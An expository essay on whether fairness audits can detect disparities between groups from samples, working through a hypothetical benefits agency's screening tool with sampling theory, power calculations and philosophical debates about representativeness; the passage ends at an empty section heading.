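# Can a data scientist know a target population well enough to detect disparities between groups?

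## Samples, target populations and group disparities

A group disparity is a difference or ratio between two groups in some rate, such as the rate at which an employer hires applicants or a diagnostic program misses a disease. Data scientists call the search for such disparities in an automated system's decisions a fairness audit. They want to make a claim about everyone in a target population, such as all the people a system will assess next year. They usually have only a sample, which is part of that population or of a similar one.

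Statisticians have argued for more than a century over what a sample can show about a population. When the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, some of his colleagues thought it dangerous. One objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts", as Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. Statisticians came to accept sampling, but some of the worry still applies to comparisons between groups. The data often include few records from the smaller group, and people in one group may be more likely to be missing than people in the other.

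### A benefits agency and its screening tool

Suppose a benefits agency runs a screening tool on 100,000 eligible applicants, 80,000 in group A and 20,000 in group B. The tool wrongly rejects 10% of group A and 15% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Accepted | 72,000 | 17,000 | 89,000 |
| Wrongly rejected | 8,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
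| Rate of wrongful rejection | 10% | 15% | 11% |

The agency does not have this table. Some applicants are ineligible, and the agency's records don't show which rejections were wrong. The agency can find out only by reviewing cases manually, which it can afford to do for only a small fraction of applicants.

The disparity in wrongful rejections is 5 percentage points, and an eligible member of group B is 1.5 times as likely as one of group A to be denied the benefit. The disparity looks mild when measured in acceptances. The tool accepts 90% of eligible people in group A and 85% in group B, so the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) is 0.85/0.90, or 0.94.

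That figure passes the field's best-known rule of thumb. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule concerns employers, but people also use it for other decisions. If group A's acceptance rate is 90%, the agency's tool fails the test only when group B's rate falls below 72%. At 72%, the tool would wrongly reject 28% of group B, nearly three times the rate for group A. The ratio of two high acceptance rates is therefore a poor way to detect a difference between two low error rates.

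The rule, part of guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, is also losing official support. The Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the guidelines' approach was inconsistent with federal employment discrimination law, and the Office of Personnel Management dropped its references to them effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a rescission to the White House for review. The commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

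Researchers on algorithmic fairness draw a related distinction. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, set out two common criteria. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions in both groups:

P(accepted | group A) = P(accepted | group B)

Equal opportunity requires equal rates among those who deserve the favourable decision:

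P(accepted | eligible, group A) = P(accepted | eligible, group B)

When everyone in the population is eligible, demographic parity and equal opportunity are the same condition, and the tool misses it by 5 points. In the agency's files the two conditions differ, because demographic parity compares all applicants and equal opportunity compares only the eligible ones. Given a record of each applicant's group, an auditor can check demographic parity from the log of decisions, but checking equal opportunity also requires the costly reviews.

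### From the target population to the usable record

Several steps lie between the 100,000 people and the figures in an analyst's spreadsheet, and a different kind of error can enter at each.

To choose cases for review, the agency needs a sampling frame, which is the list or procedure it draws cases from. Its case database is the obvious choice, but it may lack paper applications that a local office never entered, and it may list some people twice. Coverage error arises when the frame omits people who belong to the target population or includes people who do not.

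The agency then draws a sample. If every case in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, this is a probability sample, and it will differ from the frame only by chance, a difference called sampling error. If the agency instead studies people who complained through its website, it has an opt-in sample. These people selected themselves, and nobody knows each applicant's chance of ending up in the data.

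A caseworker may need a payslip or an interview to settle whether a rejection was wrong, and some applicants in the sample will not reply. Nonresponse bias arises when those who reply differ from those who do not in the thing under study. Even when applicants reply, their records can be incomplete or wrong. The applicant's group may be blank on the form (item nonresponse), the caseworker may misjudge eligibility (measurement error), or a clerk may enter the wrong code (processing error).

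Sampling error shrinks predictably as the sample grows, but the other errors may not shrink at all. Suppose half of the wrongly rejected members of group B have given up on the agency and ignore its letters, while everyone else replies. For every 100 members of group B in the sample, 15 were wrongly rejected and about 7.5 of them answer, alongside all 85 whom the tool accepted. The rate among respondents is 7.5/92.5, or 8.1%, while group A's is still 10%. Group B therefore appears to have the lower rate, although its true rate of 15% is higher. A sample ten times as large would give the same wrong answer with more apparent precision.

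The most famous failure in polling came in 1936, when the magazine *Literary Digest* surveyed more than 10 million Americans, received 2.4 million replies and forecast that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57% of the vote. Roosevelt won with 62%. Textbooks usually attribute the error to the sampling frame, because the magazine drew on telephone books and car registrations, which favoured the wealthy. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, notes that a later re-examination attributed it to nonresponse instead. Scholars could still dispute the cause forty years later because a wrong total does not show which step introduced the error.

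Survey methodologists group all of these under the name total survey error. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, describe the framework as a way of attending to the gaps between real surveys and the conditions under which probability samples give unbiased estimates. Statisticians can in principle estimate many of the components, but this takes a lot of extra design work, which most surveys do not do. *Chinks in the armor* summarises work for Statistics Sweden in which Biemer and colleagues counted seven kinds of error besides sampling error. The margin of error beside a published survey figure normally covers only sampling error.

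### What "representative" can mean

People who worry about these errors often ask whether the sample is representative, but that word has itself caused a lot of trouble. In a series of papers beginning with *Representative sampling*, the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller (1979) identified six ways it is used. One is as praise for the data, with no argument to support it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard still found this usage in twelve of the 140 papers they read, all of which introduced new datasets at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. Four senses matter for the agency.

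The most familiar kind of representative sample is the miniature, whose proportions match those of the population. If the population is 80% group A and 20% group B, a miniature of 1,000 cases contains 800 from A and 200 from B. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the group shares in a dataset are from those in a target. If the target is 30% male and 70% young, a dataset that is 25% male and 60% young has a distance of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. This measure is clear and easy to compute, but the sample of 800 and 200 would have a distance of zero even if it left out every wrongly rejected person. Chasalow and Levy point out that a perfect miniature is impossible because it would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables. Someone must therefore decide which proportions are relevant.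 Unless otherwise stated, "representative sample" here means one whose relevant proportions are close to those of the target population.

Coverage, a different ideal, requires at least some cases of every relevant kind but sets no proportions. A coverage sample for the agency would include applicants with irregular earnings or no fixed address, however few they are. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two ideals by training models to predict income from California census records, some on miniatures and some on samples that deliberately favoured unusual people. Each sample held 31,306 records. The coverage models made larger errors overall (a mean squared error of 0.83 against 0.79), but their predictions differed less between White people and Native Americans (0.9% of the data), with a gap score of 0.16 against 0.24. A second method of sampling for coverage changed both figures in the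 same directions, but by less.

Other writers use "representative" to describe how a sample was selected. Chasalow and Levy trace this usage to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who found the "generally representative sample" hard to define and defined a representative *method* instead. Such a method can produce a lopsided sample, provided the chances of selection are known and the analyst corrects for them. But the guarantee covers only how the method performs over many samples. Another statistician, Frederick Stephan, remarked in 1939 that this offers little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw", since any one sample can still give a poor estimate.

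The last sense is fitness for a given estimate, which a sample can lack even if it is a faithful miniature of its population. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) examined five image classifiers trained on HAM10000, a standard collection of skin-lesion images in which lighter skin outnumbers darker skin by about 20 to 1. That ratio may fairly reflect the patients the images came from. Yet on 167 images from Bogotá, all five classifiers were worse at identifying malignant lesions on darker skin. The test set was small and not random, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Regardless of its size, a faithful miniature can contain too few members of a small group to support any conclusion about them.

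### Why equal groups can suit a comparison

The same point applies to the agency's reviews. Suppose its budget yields 1,000 eligible applicants, drawn at random within each group, and that all of them respond. The standard error of the estimated gap, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is

√[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

where p is a group's rate of wrongful rejection and n the number of its members in the sample. With 800 from group A and 200 from group B, the standard error is 2.7 points. About 95 samples in 100 would then show a gap somewhere between −0.4 and 10.4 points, so that a few would put group A at a disadvantage. With 500 from each group the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the range narrows to between 0.9 and 9.1. A miniature would need about 1,720 cases to do as well. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group,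 so that is where extra reviews are worth most.

Sampling equal numbers from each group distorts the overall rate of wrongful rejection. Without weighting, the estimate would be 12.5%, when the true rate is 11%. The agency can easily correct this if it knows the size of each group, by weighting each group's rate by its share of the population: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%.

Borza and colleagues describe equal sampling as an efficient way to assess group disparities when the make-up of the target population is unknown. Chasalow and Levy note that some researchers call datasets with equal subgroups "user-representative", which shows how broadly the word can be used. The advice to sample groups equally applies to measuring disparities and does not carry over to training a model. Borza and colleagues found that oversampling an under-represented group can produce a classifier with *greater* bias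 against that group.

### Three standards of knowing

Whether the data scientist can *know* that the tool treats group B worse depends, too, on what knowing demands.

Proof is the strictest standard, and the agency cannot prove that the gap is 5 points without reviewing every case correctly. A random draw of 500 people from each group could happen to include nobody whom the tool wrongly rejected. The chance of this is less than one in 10^58, which is negligible in practice but not zero. The agency can prove some weaker claims. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard observe that even a small, unrepresentative set of data can refute a claim that something never happens. A single confirmed wrongful rejection therefore disproves the claim that the tool never turns away an eligible person, but it proves nothing about the rates of wrongful rejection.

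A second standard requires a well-founded belief with a stated error rate. Neyman's definition of a representative method, which Zhao quotes, fits this standard. The analyst attaches an interval to every possible sample, and the method is representative if the intervals miss the true value no more often than a limit fixed in advance, whatever the population is like. At a limit of 5%, an agency that found a gap of 5 points between its two groups of 500 would report an interval of roughly 0.9 to 9.1 points. The stated error rate accounts only for unlucky draws, so it is correct only if the other steps in the inference are sound. The applicants who ignored their letters in the earlier example would make it invalid.

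The third standard is enough assurance for the decision at hand. An interval of 0.9 to 9.1 points excludes zero, which may be enough reason to send group B's rejections to a second caseworker, a cheap step that the agency can reverse. But if the agency's policy is to replace the tool when the gap exceeds 2 points, the same interval is inconclusive because it includes values above and below 2. The evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be, so people who agree on the numbers can still disagree about whether they know enough.

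People hold five views on what samples can show, and only some of their dispute comes from holding one another to different standards. Some say random selection is enough, because a well-run probability sample supports claims about the target population at a stated risk of error. Sceptics say no sample can be shown to be representative, because it can be checked only on characteristics that someone has already measured in the whole population. Many working statisticians hold that weighting or modelling a skewed sample to fit known population figures can repair it. More cautious analysts accept only a range of values rather than a single estimate, with the range as wide as the missing data and the stated assumptions require. Others say that comparing groups does not require a representative sample, as long as the way people entered the data does not distort the comparison.

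## The view that random selection is enough

Random selection has dominated official statistics since Jerzy Neyman redefined the representative method in a 1934 paper. Until then, as Rao (2011) recounts in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, statisticians either gave everyone the same chance of selection or chose a sample by hand so that its averages matched known population averages. Neyman showed that hand-chosen samples can do badly when the assumptions behind the choice are wrong. He also showed that the chances of selection don't have to be equal, provided the statistician knows them. His limit on how often confidence intervals miss the true value holds "whatever the unknown properties of the finite population".

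Random selection appeals to anyone looking for disparities because it relies on known probabilities. The tool either did or did not wrongly reject each eligible applicant at the benefits agency, whether or not anyone reviews the file. Chance enters only when the agency draws files for review, and the agency knows the odds because it runs the lottery. Statisticians call this design-based inference because the probabilities come from the sampling design. The main alternative, model-based inference, treats the applicants as random draws from a larger hypothetical population, or adds a random error to an equation for the outcome. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) calls such sources of randomness "largely allegorical", whereas the agency actually holds its lottery.

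Models can get more out of a small sample, but they can also be wrong. *Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General"* (2011), by a government statistician, reports that in 1983 Hansen, Madow and Tepping preferred design-based inference for describing a population from a reasonably large and well-designed survey. Their reason was that it avoids the errors of a misspecified model and gives up little precision. A fairness audit is mostly descriptive work of this sort.

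### Where the margin of error comes from

Give each applicant a score of 1 if the tool wrongly rejected them and 0 if it did not. Draw one applicant at random from a group whose rate of wrongful rejection is p. The score is 1 with probability p, so its average over many draws is p and its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n. If the agency draws from the two groups separately, the chance errors in the two rates are independent, so their variances, p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A and p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B, add even though the agency is subtracting one rate from the other. The square root of the sum is the standard error given in the previous section. About 95% of large samples give an estimated gap within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap. This range gives the earlier margins of ±5.4 points for 800 and 200 cases and ±4.1 points for 500 from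 each group.

The derivation uses nothing about the applicants except the two rates. It doesn't matter whether the wrongful rejections cluster in one district or age band, since the lottery selects people regardless of district or age. The size of the group hardly matters either, since a sample of 500 is almost as precise for a group of 20 million as for a group of 20,000. Drawing without replacement multiplies the variance by roughly 1 − n/N, where n is the sample size and N is the size of the group. For 500 people out of 20,000, the factor is 0.975, which reduces the margin of error by about 1%.

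Neyman's guarantee is for large samples and can fail in small ones. The agency doesn't know the true rates, so it has to use the sample rates in the formula. Suppose a small group has a true wrongful rejection rate of 10% and the agency reviews 20 of its members' files. About 12% of the time, it will find no wrongful rejections, and the formula will give a standard error of zero. An exact calculation would show that the 20 files are compatible with any rate up to about 14%.

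Randomisation can also help with errors that arise after the draw. If one strict caseworker reviews most of group B's files, a gap between the groups may reflect only that caseworker's habits. Rao describes how the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis gave each interviewer in large Indian surveys a random part of the sample so that he could measure differences between interviewers. A study of the 1950 US census found that such differences were a large source of error for small areas, which is partly why the Census Bureau introduced self-completed postal forms in 1960. The agency could assign files to caseworkers at random at almost no cost, but this would not correct a mistake that all the caseworkers share.

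### What a small group costs

An interval describes the uncertainty after the reviews are in. Before paying for them, the agency will want to know its chance of detecting a disparity of a given size, called the power of the test. Testing at the 5% level, the agency reports a disparity when the estimated gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so when no gap exists, it will wrongly report one 5% of the time. If the true gap is 5 points, the sample of 800 and 200 would detect it only about 45% of the time, and the sample of 500 and 500 about 67% of the time.

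Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, work backwards from the power an auditor wants. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors wide. With equal groups, solving for the number of cases in each gives

n = 2.8² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (true gap − tolerated gap)²

The tolerated gap is zero if the agency wants to detect any disparity. In the previous section, though, its policy was to replace the tool only if the gap exceeded 2 points.

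| What the agency wants to detect | True rates | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 10% and 15% | 683 |
| A gap above 2 points | 10% and 15% | 1,897 |
| Any gap | 10% and 12.5% | 2,504 |

A common variant of the formula, which computes the threshold as if both groups had the same rate, gives 686 instead of 683. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small disparity requires a large sample, as does showing that a disparity exceeds a tolerance when it is only slightly above it.

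The number of cases an agency must review rises steeply when a group is small. Suppose a group makes up 2% of a large population and the agency draws cases without regard to group. It would need to review about 20,300 cases. That is fewer than the roughly 34,300 it would take to obtain 686 members of the group, because the agency would know the majority's rate almost exactly and could tolerate more uncertainty about the minority's. If the agency can oversample, by drawing the small group at a higher rate, it needs only 686 cases from each group, or 1,372 in all. Oversampling requires a database that records who belongs to the group.

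All these figures count eligible applicants, so if half the applicants are ineligible, the agency has to review twice as many files. Singh and colleagues point out that an error rate defined only for people with a certain true status needs more data than a simple comparison of decisions. In their example, which uses a model that predicts income from census records, checking for a gap in true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many cases as checking demographic parity.

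Their formula for the best division between groups, known as Neyman allocation, makes each group's share proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. For the agency's 1,000 reviews, this gives about 457 to group A and 543 to group B. The gain over 500 each is negligible, so an agency that has no idea of the rates in advance loses little by dividing its reviews equally.

A test that finds no disparity does not establish parity. With 800 and 200 cases, the agency would miss the 5-point gap more often than it found it, and would then be wrong to announce that the tool treats the groups alike. Singh and colleagues suggest that an internal auditor who wants to conclude that a model is fair should reverse the test, by assuming the model is unfair and checking whether the data refute that assumption.

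### Overlapping groups and many comparisons

People belong to several groups at once, and a tool can look fair on each characteristic separately while treating some combinations badly. For example, with four subgroups of equal size, a tool might wrongly reject 5% of the men in group A and 5% of the women in group B, but 15% of the women in group A and 15% of the men in group B. The rate would be 10% for men, for women, and for each group, so an auditor who checked sex and group separately would find no disparity.

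Checking every combination of characteristics leaves few cases in each. Two groups, two sexes, five age bands and five regions make 100 combinations, so 1,000 reviews provide an average of ten cases for each. More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If an auditor made 50 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real disparity existed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 50 comparisons. The auditor would then need about 1,490 cases per group, instead of 683, for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap.

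Auditors often respond by pooling data. Combining three years of reviews triples the sample, but the result is an average over a period in which the tool may have changed. Combining small groups also averages out the differences between them. If one of five equally small groups has a rate of 25% and the other four have 10%, the combined rate is 13%, which hides how much worse the first group is treated.

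Statisticians can also pool partially, by "borrowing strength" across groups or areas. In the simplest version, they estimate a small group's rate as a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate. Suppose a group has 50 reviewed cases and a sample rate of 20%, and the overall rate is 11%. If the overall rate gets the weight of 100 cases, the estimate is (100 × 11% + 50 × 20%)/150, or 14%. This is steadier than the raw 20%, but it rests on the assumption that the group resembles everyone else, which is what an auditor is trying to test. Rao regards such models as vital where a group's own sample is tiny or empty, but warns that in large samples even small errors in a model can cause serious problems. A data scientist who borrows strength is no longer taking a purely design-based approach, because the result depends on the model as well as on random selection.

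In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) present a method for examining many overlapping groups jointly. It covers two tasks, certifying and flagging. *Certifying* means setting limits on the disparity in every group so that all the limits hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Flagging* means listing groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance while controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false entries on the list. They use the weaker standard for flagging because wrongly certifying a model as fair does more harm than wrongly flagging a group.

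To certify, Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap, a method that imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data. In each new sample they compute how far every group's disparity has moved from its original value and keep the largest movement. After several hundred rounds, they use the usual size of this largest movement to set the margins for all groups at once. Very small groups would dominate this calculation because their rates vary so much between samples, so they scale each movement according to the size of the group. Small groups still have wide margins, but the method uses the data more efficiently than the Bonferroni correction because it accounts for the overlap between groups.

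They applied it to COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using 6,781 records obtained by the news organisation ProPublica. They looked for groups whose false positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend but were scored as high-risk) was at least 5 percentage points above average. With the false discovery rate held at 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. The disparity among African-American defendants was also concentrated in the young. ProPublica's earlier analysis compared races and located the problem less precisely.

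They also examined the measure that the makers of COMPAS preferred, which is how often defendants scored as high-risk go on to reoffend. They certified, with 90% confidence, that this rate was at least 1.87 points higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants. This supports the makers' claim that the rate was not lower for African-American defendants.

Their guarantee also depends on having a large sample. In simulations, limits that should have held simultaneously 90% of the time did so in 82–84% of trials with 100 observations and in 88–91% with 1,600. More importantly, the guarantee requires the audit data to be independent draws from the distribution the auditor cares about. One of their tests, on census records of income, met this requirement by drawing audit samples at random from a fixed file, and the false discovery rate stayed well below its limit. The COMPAS records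 are not a random sample of the defendants a court will see next year, so the guarantee holds for those defendants only if the old records happen to behave like one.

### Do most large samples match their populations?

Donald Williams and David Stove argued that a sample can support a claim about a population even if it was not selected at random. David Hume had asked what could justify any inference from things people have observed to things they have not. Williams answered in 1947 with an argument from the mathematics of sampling, which Stove improved in 1986. *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (Campbell and Franklin, 2004) defends their argument.

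If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, and you know nothing else relevant, you should be 99% confident that the next ball drawn will be red. The same reasoning applies to a much larger barrel that contains every possible sample of a given size from some population. Whatever the population's make-up, nearly all of these samples roughly match it. Your sample comes from this barrel, so you should be highly confident that it matches the population and, since matching works in both directions, that the population matches your sample.

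The mathematical premise is true. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* gives Stove's version, in which at least 99% of all possible samples of 250,000 have a proportion within one percentage point of the population's. The standard deviation of the sample proportion is at most √(0.25/250,000), or 0.1 percentage points, so an error of one point is at least ten standard deviations, and by Chebyshev's inequality at most 1 in 100 samples are that far out. Even for samples of only 500 from the agency's group B, about 99% of all possible samples have a rate within 4 points of the true 15%.

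The argument has no premise about how the sample was drawn. If it is sound, the agency could study the applicants who complained through its website instead of choosing applicants by lottery.

Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, objected that Stove's proof depends on an unstated assumption of randomness. Campbell and Franklin discuss his example of a sealed room with a million balls, each black or white. Someone inside passes out a ball and takes it back 3,000 times, and 95% of the balls passed out are black. Indurkhya denied that you can infer much about the room from this, since the person might be using the same two balls throughout, one black and one white. Marcus Giaquinto made a similar point with ravens. If many ravens were white but lived in remote places, nearly all the ravens anyone saw would be black, even though most *possible* samples of ravens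 would include the white ones in the right proportion.

Campbell and Franklin reply that the critics ask for too much. To know that a sample is unbiased, you would already have to know the make-up of the population, and then you wouldn't need a sample. They say it is enough to have no reason to think the sample is biased. If a dog fetches a ball from the barrel, you should expect a red one unless you have grounds to suspect that somebody trained the dog to avoid red. The sealed room is different because the set-up is suspicious. They add that the critics rely on the same reasoning. Someone who trusts a random sample argues that most large random samples match the population, so this one probably does. The argument for trusting any large sample has the same form, with the word "random" removed, and Campbell and Franklin see no way to accept the first argument and reject the second.

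If the form is the same, the difference must lie in what else the analyst knows. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* gives an example. An urn holds 999 white balls and one black ball, the black ball has a compartment of its own, and you know that you are about to draw from that compartment. Your ball is in the urn, and 99.9% of the balls in the urn are white, but you would be foolish to expect a white one. Making every ball's serial number equally likely does not help if you still know which compartment you are reaching into, because the chances have to be even with respect to colour. For the agency, selection must therefore be unrelated to wrongful rejection. A lottery ensures this for the draw itself, but a website complaint form almost certainly does not, because people complain when they think the tool has wronged them.

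Campbell and Franklin would give the agency much the same advice as the other side about the complaint form, which is a sample with a known defect. They accept that opinion pollsters should take care to cover different kinds of people, because experience has shown that a survey of one suburb can mislead. The two sides differ over a sample that nobody has particular reason to distrust. Here the reply seems too generous for data about people, because it lets an analyst who has never asked how the records reached the file be more confident than one who asked and found a problem. A lottery gives the analyst a positive reason to rule out a whole class of biases, including those nobody has thought of.

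Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, raises a more technical difficulty with inferring "this A is probably B" from "most As are B". Suppose 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, but 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. A common rule is to use the figure for the narrowest group you have statistics for. If you know only that a man is 21, the rule gives 17%. If you then learn that he has tuberculosis, it gives 97%. If you learn instead that he does not, it still gives 17%, because you have no separate figure for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis. Under standard probability theory, however, the first figure must be an average of the other two, weighted by how likely you thought he was to have tuberculosis. That average is 17% only if you were certain from the start that he did not have it. Williamson concludes that the rule does not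 fit standard probability theory and defends a non-standard theory that can accommodate it. He finds a related problem with matching one's beliefs to known chances, so the difficulty also affects lotteries.

Neyman's approach avoids this problem because it does not specify how confident anyone should be in a particular sample. It guarantees only that the method will rarely fail, which may be of little use to someone who can see that their own sample is unrepresentative.

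### When the draw is visibly unlucky

The statistician Debabrata Basu made fun of such promises in a story about a circus (Basu 1971, *The Circus Example*). The circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, whose weight was average three years earlier, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection, and they compromise on a lottery that gives Sambo a 99% chance and each of the others 1 in 4,900. The lottery picks Sambo. The statistician then applies the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard formula that divides each measurement by its chance of selection, and multiplies Sambo's weight by 100/99. When the owner asks about Jumbo, the big elephant, the statistician admits that he would have multiplied Jumbo's weight by 4,900 if the lottery had picked him, and he loses his job.

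Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so that the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The formula gives 4.04 tonnes if the lottery picks Sambo and 19,600 tonnes if it picks any other elephant. Its average over repeated lotteries is 0.99 × 4.04 + 0.01 × 19,600, which is 200 tonnes. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but it is far from the truth in every possible sample (*Basu on Survey Sampling*, 2011).

A defender of random selection can fairly answer that no competent statistician would use this lottery with this formula. Banerjee (2023), in *Finite Population Survey Sampling*, sets out a model under which the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would be sensible, in which each unit's value is roughly proportional to its chance of selection. For the circus to fit this model, Sambo would have to weigh about 4,850 times as much as any other elephant. The fault therefore lies with a bad design, not with random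 selection itself. Basu also had a deeper objection, which Di Zio and colleagues (2023) describe as a conflict with the likelihood principle. Under that principle, the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Samples that the lottery could have picked but did not should therefore be irrelevant, yet design-based error rates are entirely about such samples.

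The two schools hardly differ in practice for an ordinary random sample. Banerjee shows that a Bayesian analysis of a simple random sample, with very vague prior beliefs, gives exactly the same interval for an average as the classical method. Basu's objection matters more when the analyst can see that the sample drawn is unusual.

Suppose 30% of group B have irregular earnings, and the tool wrongly rejects 36% of them but only 6% of the rest, for an overall rate of 15%. The agency draws 500 members of group B at random and finds that 170 of them, or 34%, have irregular earnings. A draw at least this far from 30% in either direction happens about one time in 20. Samples with this make-up give an average rate of 16.2%, which is above the true 15%. The interval is still correct in Neyman's sense, because the method used to calculate it produces intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of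 draws. But the agency can see from its own database that the sample has too many irregular earners, and it would be odd to ignore that. Under Campbell and Franklin's rule, the agency should also be less confident, because it now has a reason to think the sample is unrepresentative.

Design-based statisticians would prevent such draws through stratification, which means dividing the frame into parts and drawing a fixed number at random from each. The agency would take 150 applicants with irregular earnings and 350 without. Every draw then has the right proportion of applicants with irregular earnings, and the variance of group B's estimated rate falls by about 15%. Neyman's 1934 paper was largely about how to stratify well. Drawing separate samples from groups A and B is also a form of stratification.

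Stratification works only for characteristics that the frame already records, and only for a few of them at a time. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 strata, more than the agency's 500 cases could fill. Some imbalance will always remain on characteristics not used for stratification, including unrecorded ones. The margin of error allows for these hidden imbalances on average over all draws, which is an advantage of random selection over hand-picking, but the agency cannot tell whether its own draw is badly unbalanced.

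### People the lottery cannot reach

So far, we have assumed that every applicant had a chance of selection and that every selected case produced a usable record. Rao, who favours the design-based approach, states that errors of coverage, nonresponse and measurement require models whichever approach a statistician takes.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 eligible people in group B applied on paper and that a local office never entered their forms in the database. Applying the tool's rules by hand wrongly rejected half of them. The other 19,000 then include 2,500 wrongful rejections, a rate of 13.2%. A larger random sample from the database will only give an estimate closer to 13.2%, and the gap with group A will look like 3.2 points when it is really 5. Reviewing every file in the database would remove all the sampling error but would not correct this mistake. Refusals cause a similar problem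 because the agency controls whom it writes to but not who answers. Singh and colleagues advise auditors who cannot sample the target population at random to state their conclusions in terms of the population they did sample.

Future applicants are a harder case because the agency cannot add them to any list. Singh and colleagues note that an audit's target is typically the people who will be subject to a model's predictions, but a random sample of this year's applicants supports claims only about this year's applicants. *On the two-phase framework for joint model and design-based inference* states that staying within the finite-population framework "limits our inference to the reference population only".

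To go further, the data scientist has to treat both years' applicants as draws from a common source, which statisticians call a superpopulation. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) defines the design-based target as an average over N fixed units, and the superpopulation target as a feature of the distribution that produced them. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) quotes a 1908 paper in which the statistician who wrote as "Student" assumed a sample from an indefinitely large population and added in a note that this population "need not actually exist".

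The tool may change as well as the applicants. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about one fixed model from uncertainty about the process that generates its training data. An audit of this year's tool addresses the first kind. If the agency retrains the tool every year, it may care more about whether its data tend to produce unfair tools. The paper provides estimates and intervals for disparities in the data-generating process, but its methods also assume that the records are independent draws from a single distribution.

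If that assumption held from one year to the next, the agency could predict next year's rate of wrongful rejection closely. For example, if each of 20,000 eligible members of group B had a 15% chance of wrongful rejection in both years, luck alone would rarely move next year's rate more than half a percentage point from 15%. But the rate could move much more if a recession brought in thousands of people with irregular earnings or the agency redesigned its form, and random selection this year does not protect against either change.

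## The view that no sample can be shown to be representative

The benefits agency can compare the files it reviewed with the rest of its database on age, district and type of earnings, but not on wrongful rejection, because it does not know which of the unreviewed rejections were wrong. Sceptics conclude that nobody can show a sample to be representative in the one respect that matters. Campbell and Franklin agree that the comparison cannot be made, but take this as a reason to trust any sample that has aroused no suspicion. The sceptics reply that analysts may have no suspicions only because they lack information.

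### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers know this problem from a debate about causation. Researchers often measure the effect of a drug or policy in one population and want to predict its effect in another. To justify the prediction, they need to show that the two populations are alike in whatever produces the effect. Suppose X causes Y in the first population through an intermediate step, Z. If the researchers confirm that X leads to Z and Z leads to Y in the second population too, they already know that X causes Y there, and the original study adds nothing. Khosrowi (2019) explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that the philosopher Daniel Steel called this the extrapolator's circle, developing a point LaFollette and Shanks had made in the 1990s.

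The circle remains even when a researcher corrects for known differences between populations. Smaller classes may help pupils more where teachers are better, so a researcher might adjust the predicted benefit for the quality of teachers in the new place. This works only if teacher quality affects the benefit in the same way in both places. Khosrowi gives the example of supplementary lessons, which might help pupils in one population but harm them in another where classmates look down on anyone who needs extra teaching. To rule out such a difference, the researcher has to study the new population in detail, and may end up measuring the effect there directly.

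Rates raise the same circular problem. To show directly that the people it reviewed were wrongly rejected at the same rate as all 20,000 eligible members of group B, the agency would already need to know that rate, which is what it is trying to estimate.

The analogy is imperfect, because Steel's two populations can differ for any reason, while a sample is part of its population and can differ from it only because of how people came to be included. If the agency draws the sample by lottery, it avoids the circularity at that step, because it can rule out a biased selection without knowing anybody's outcome. But the circularity remains for people who never reply and people missing from the database.

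### Why the data cannot show what is missing

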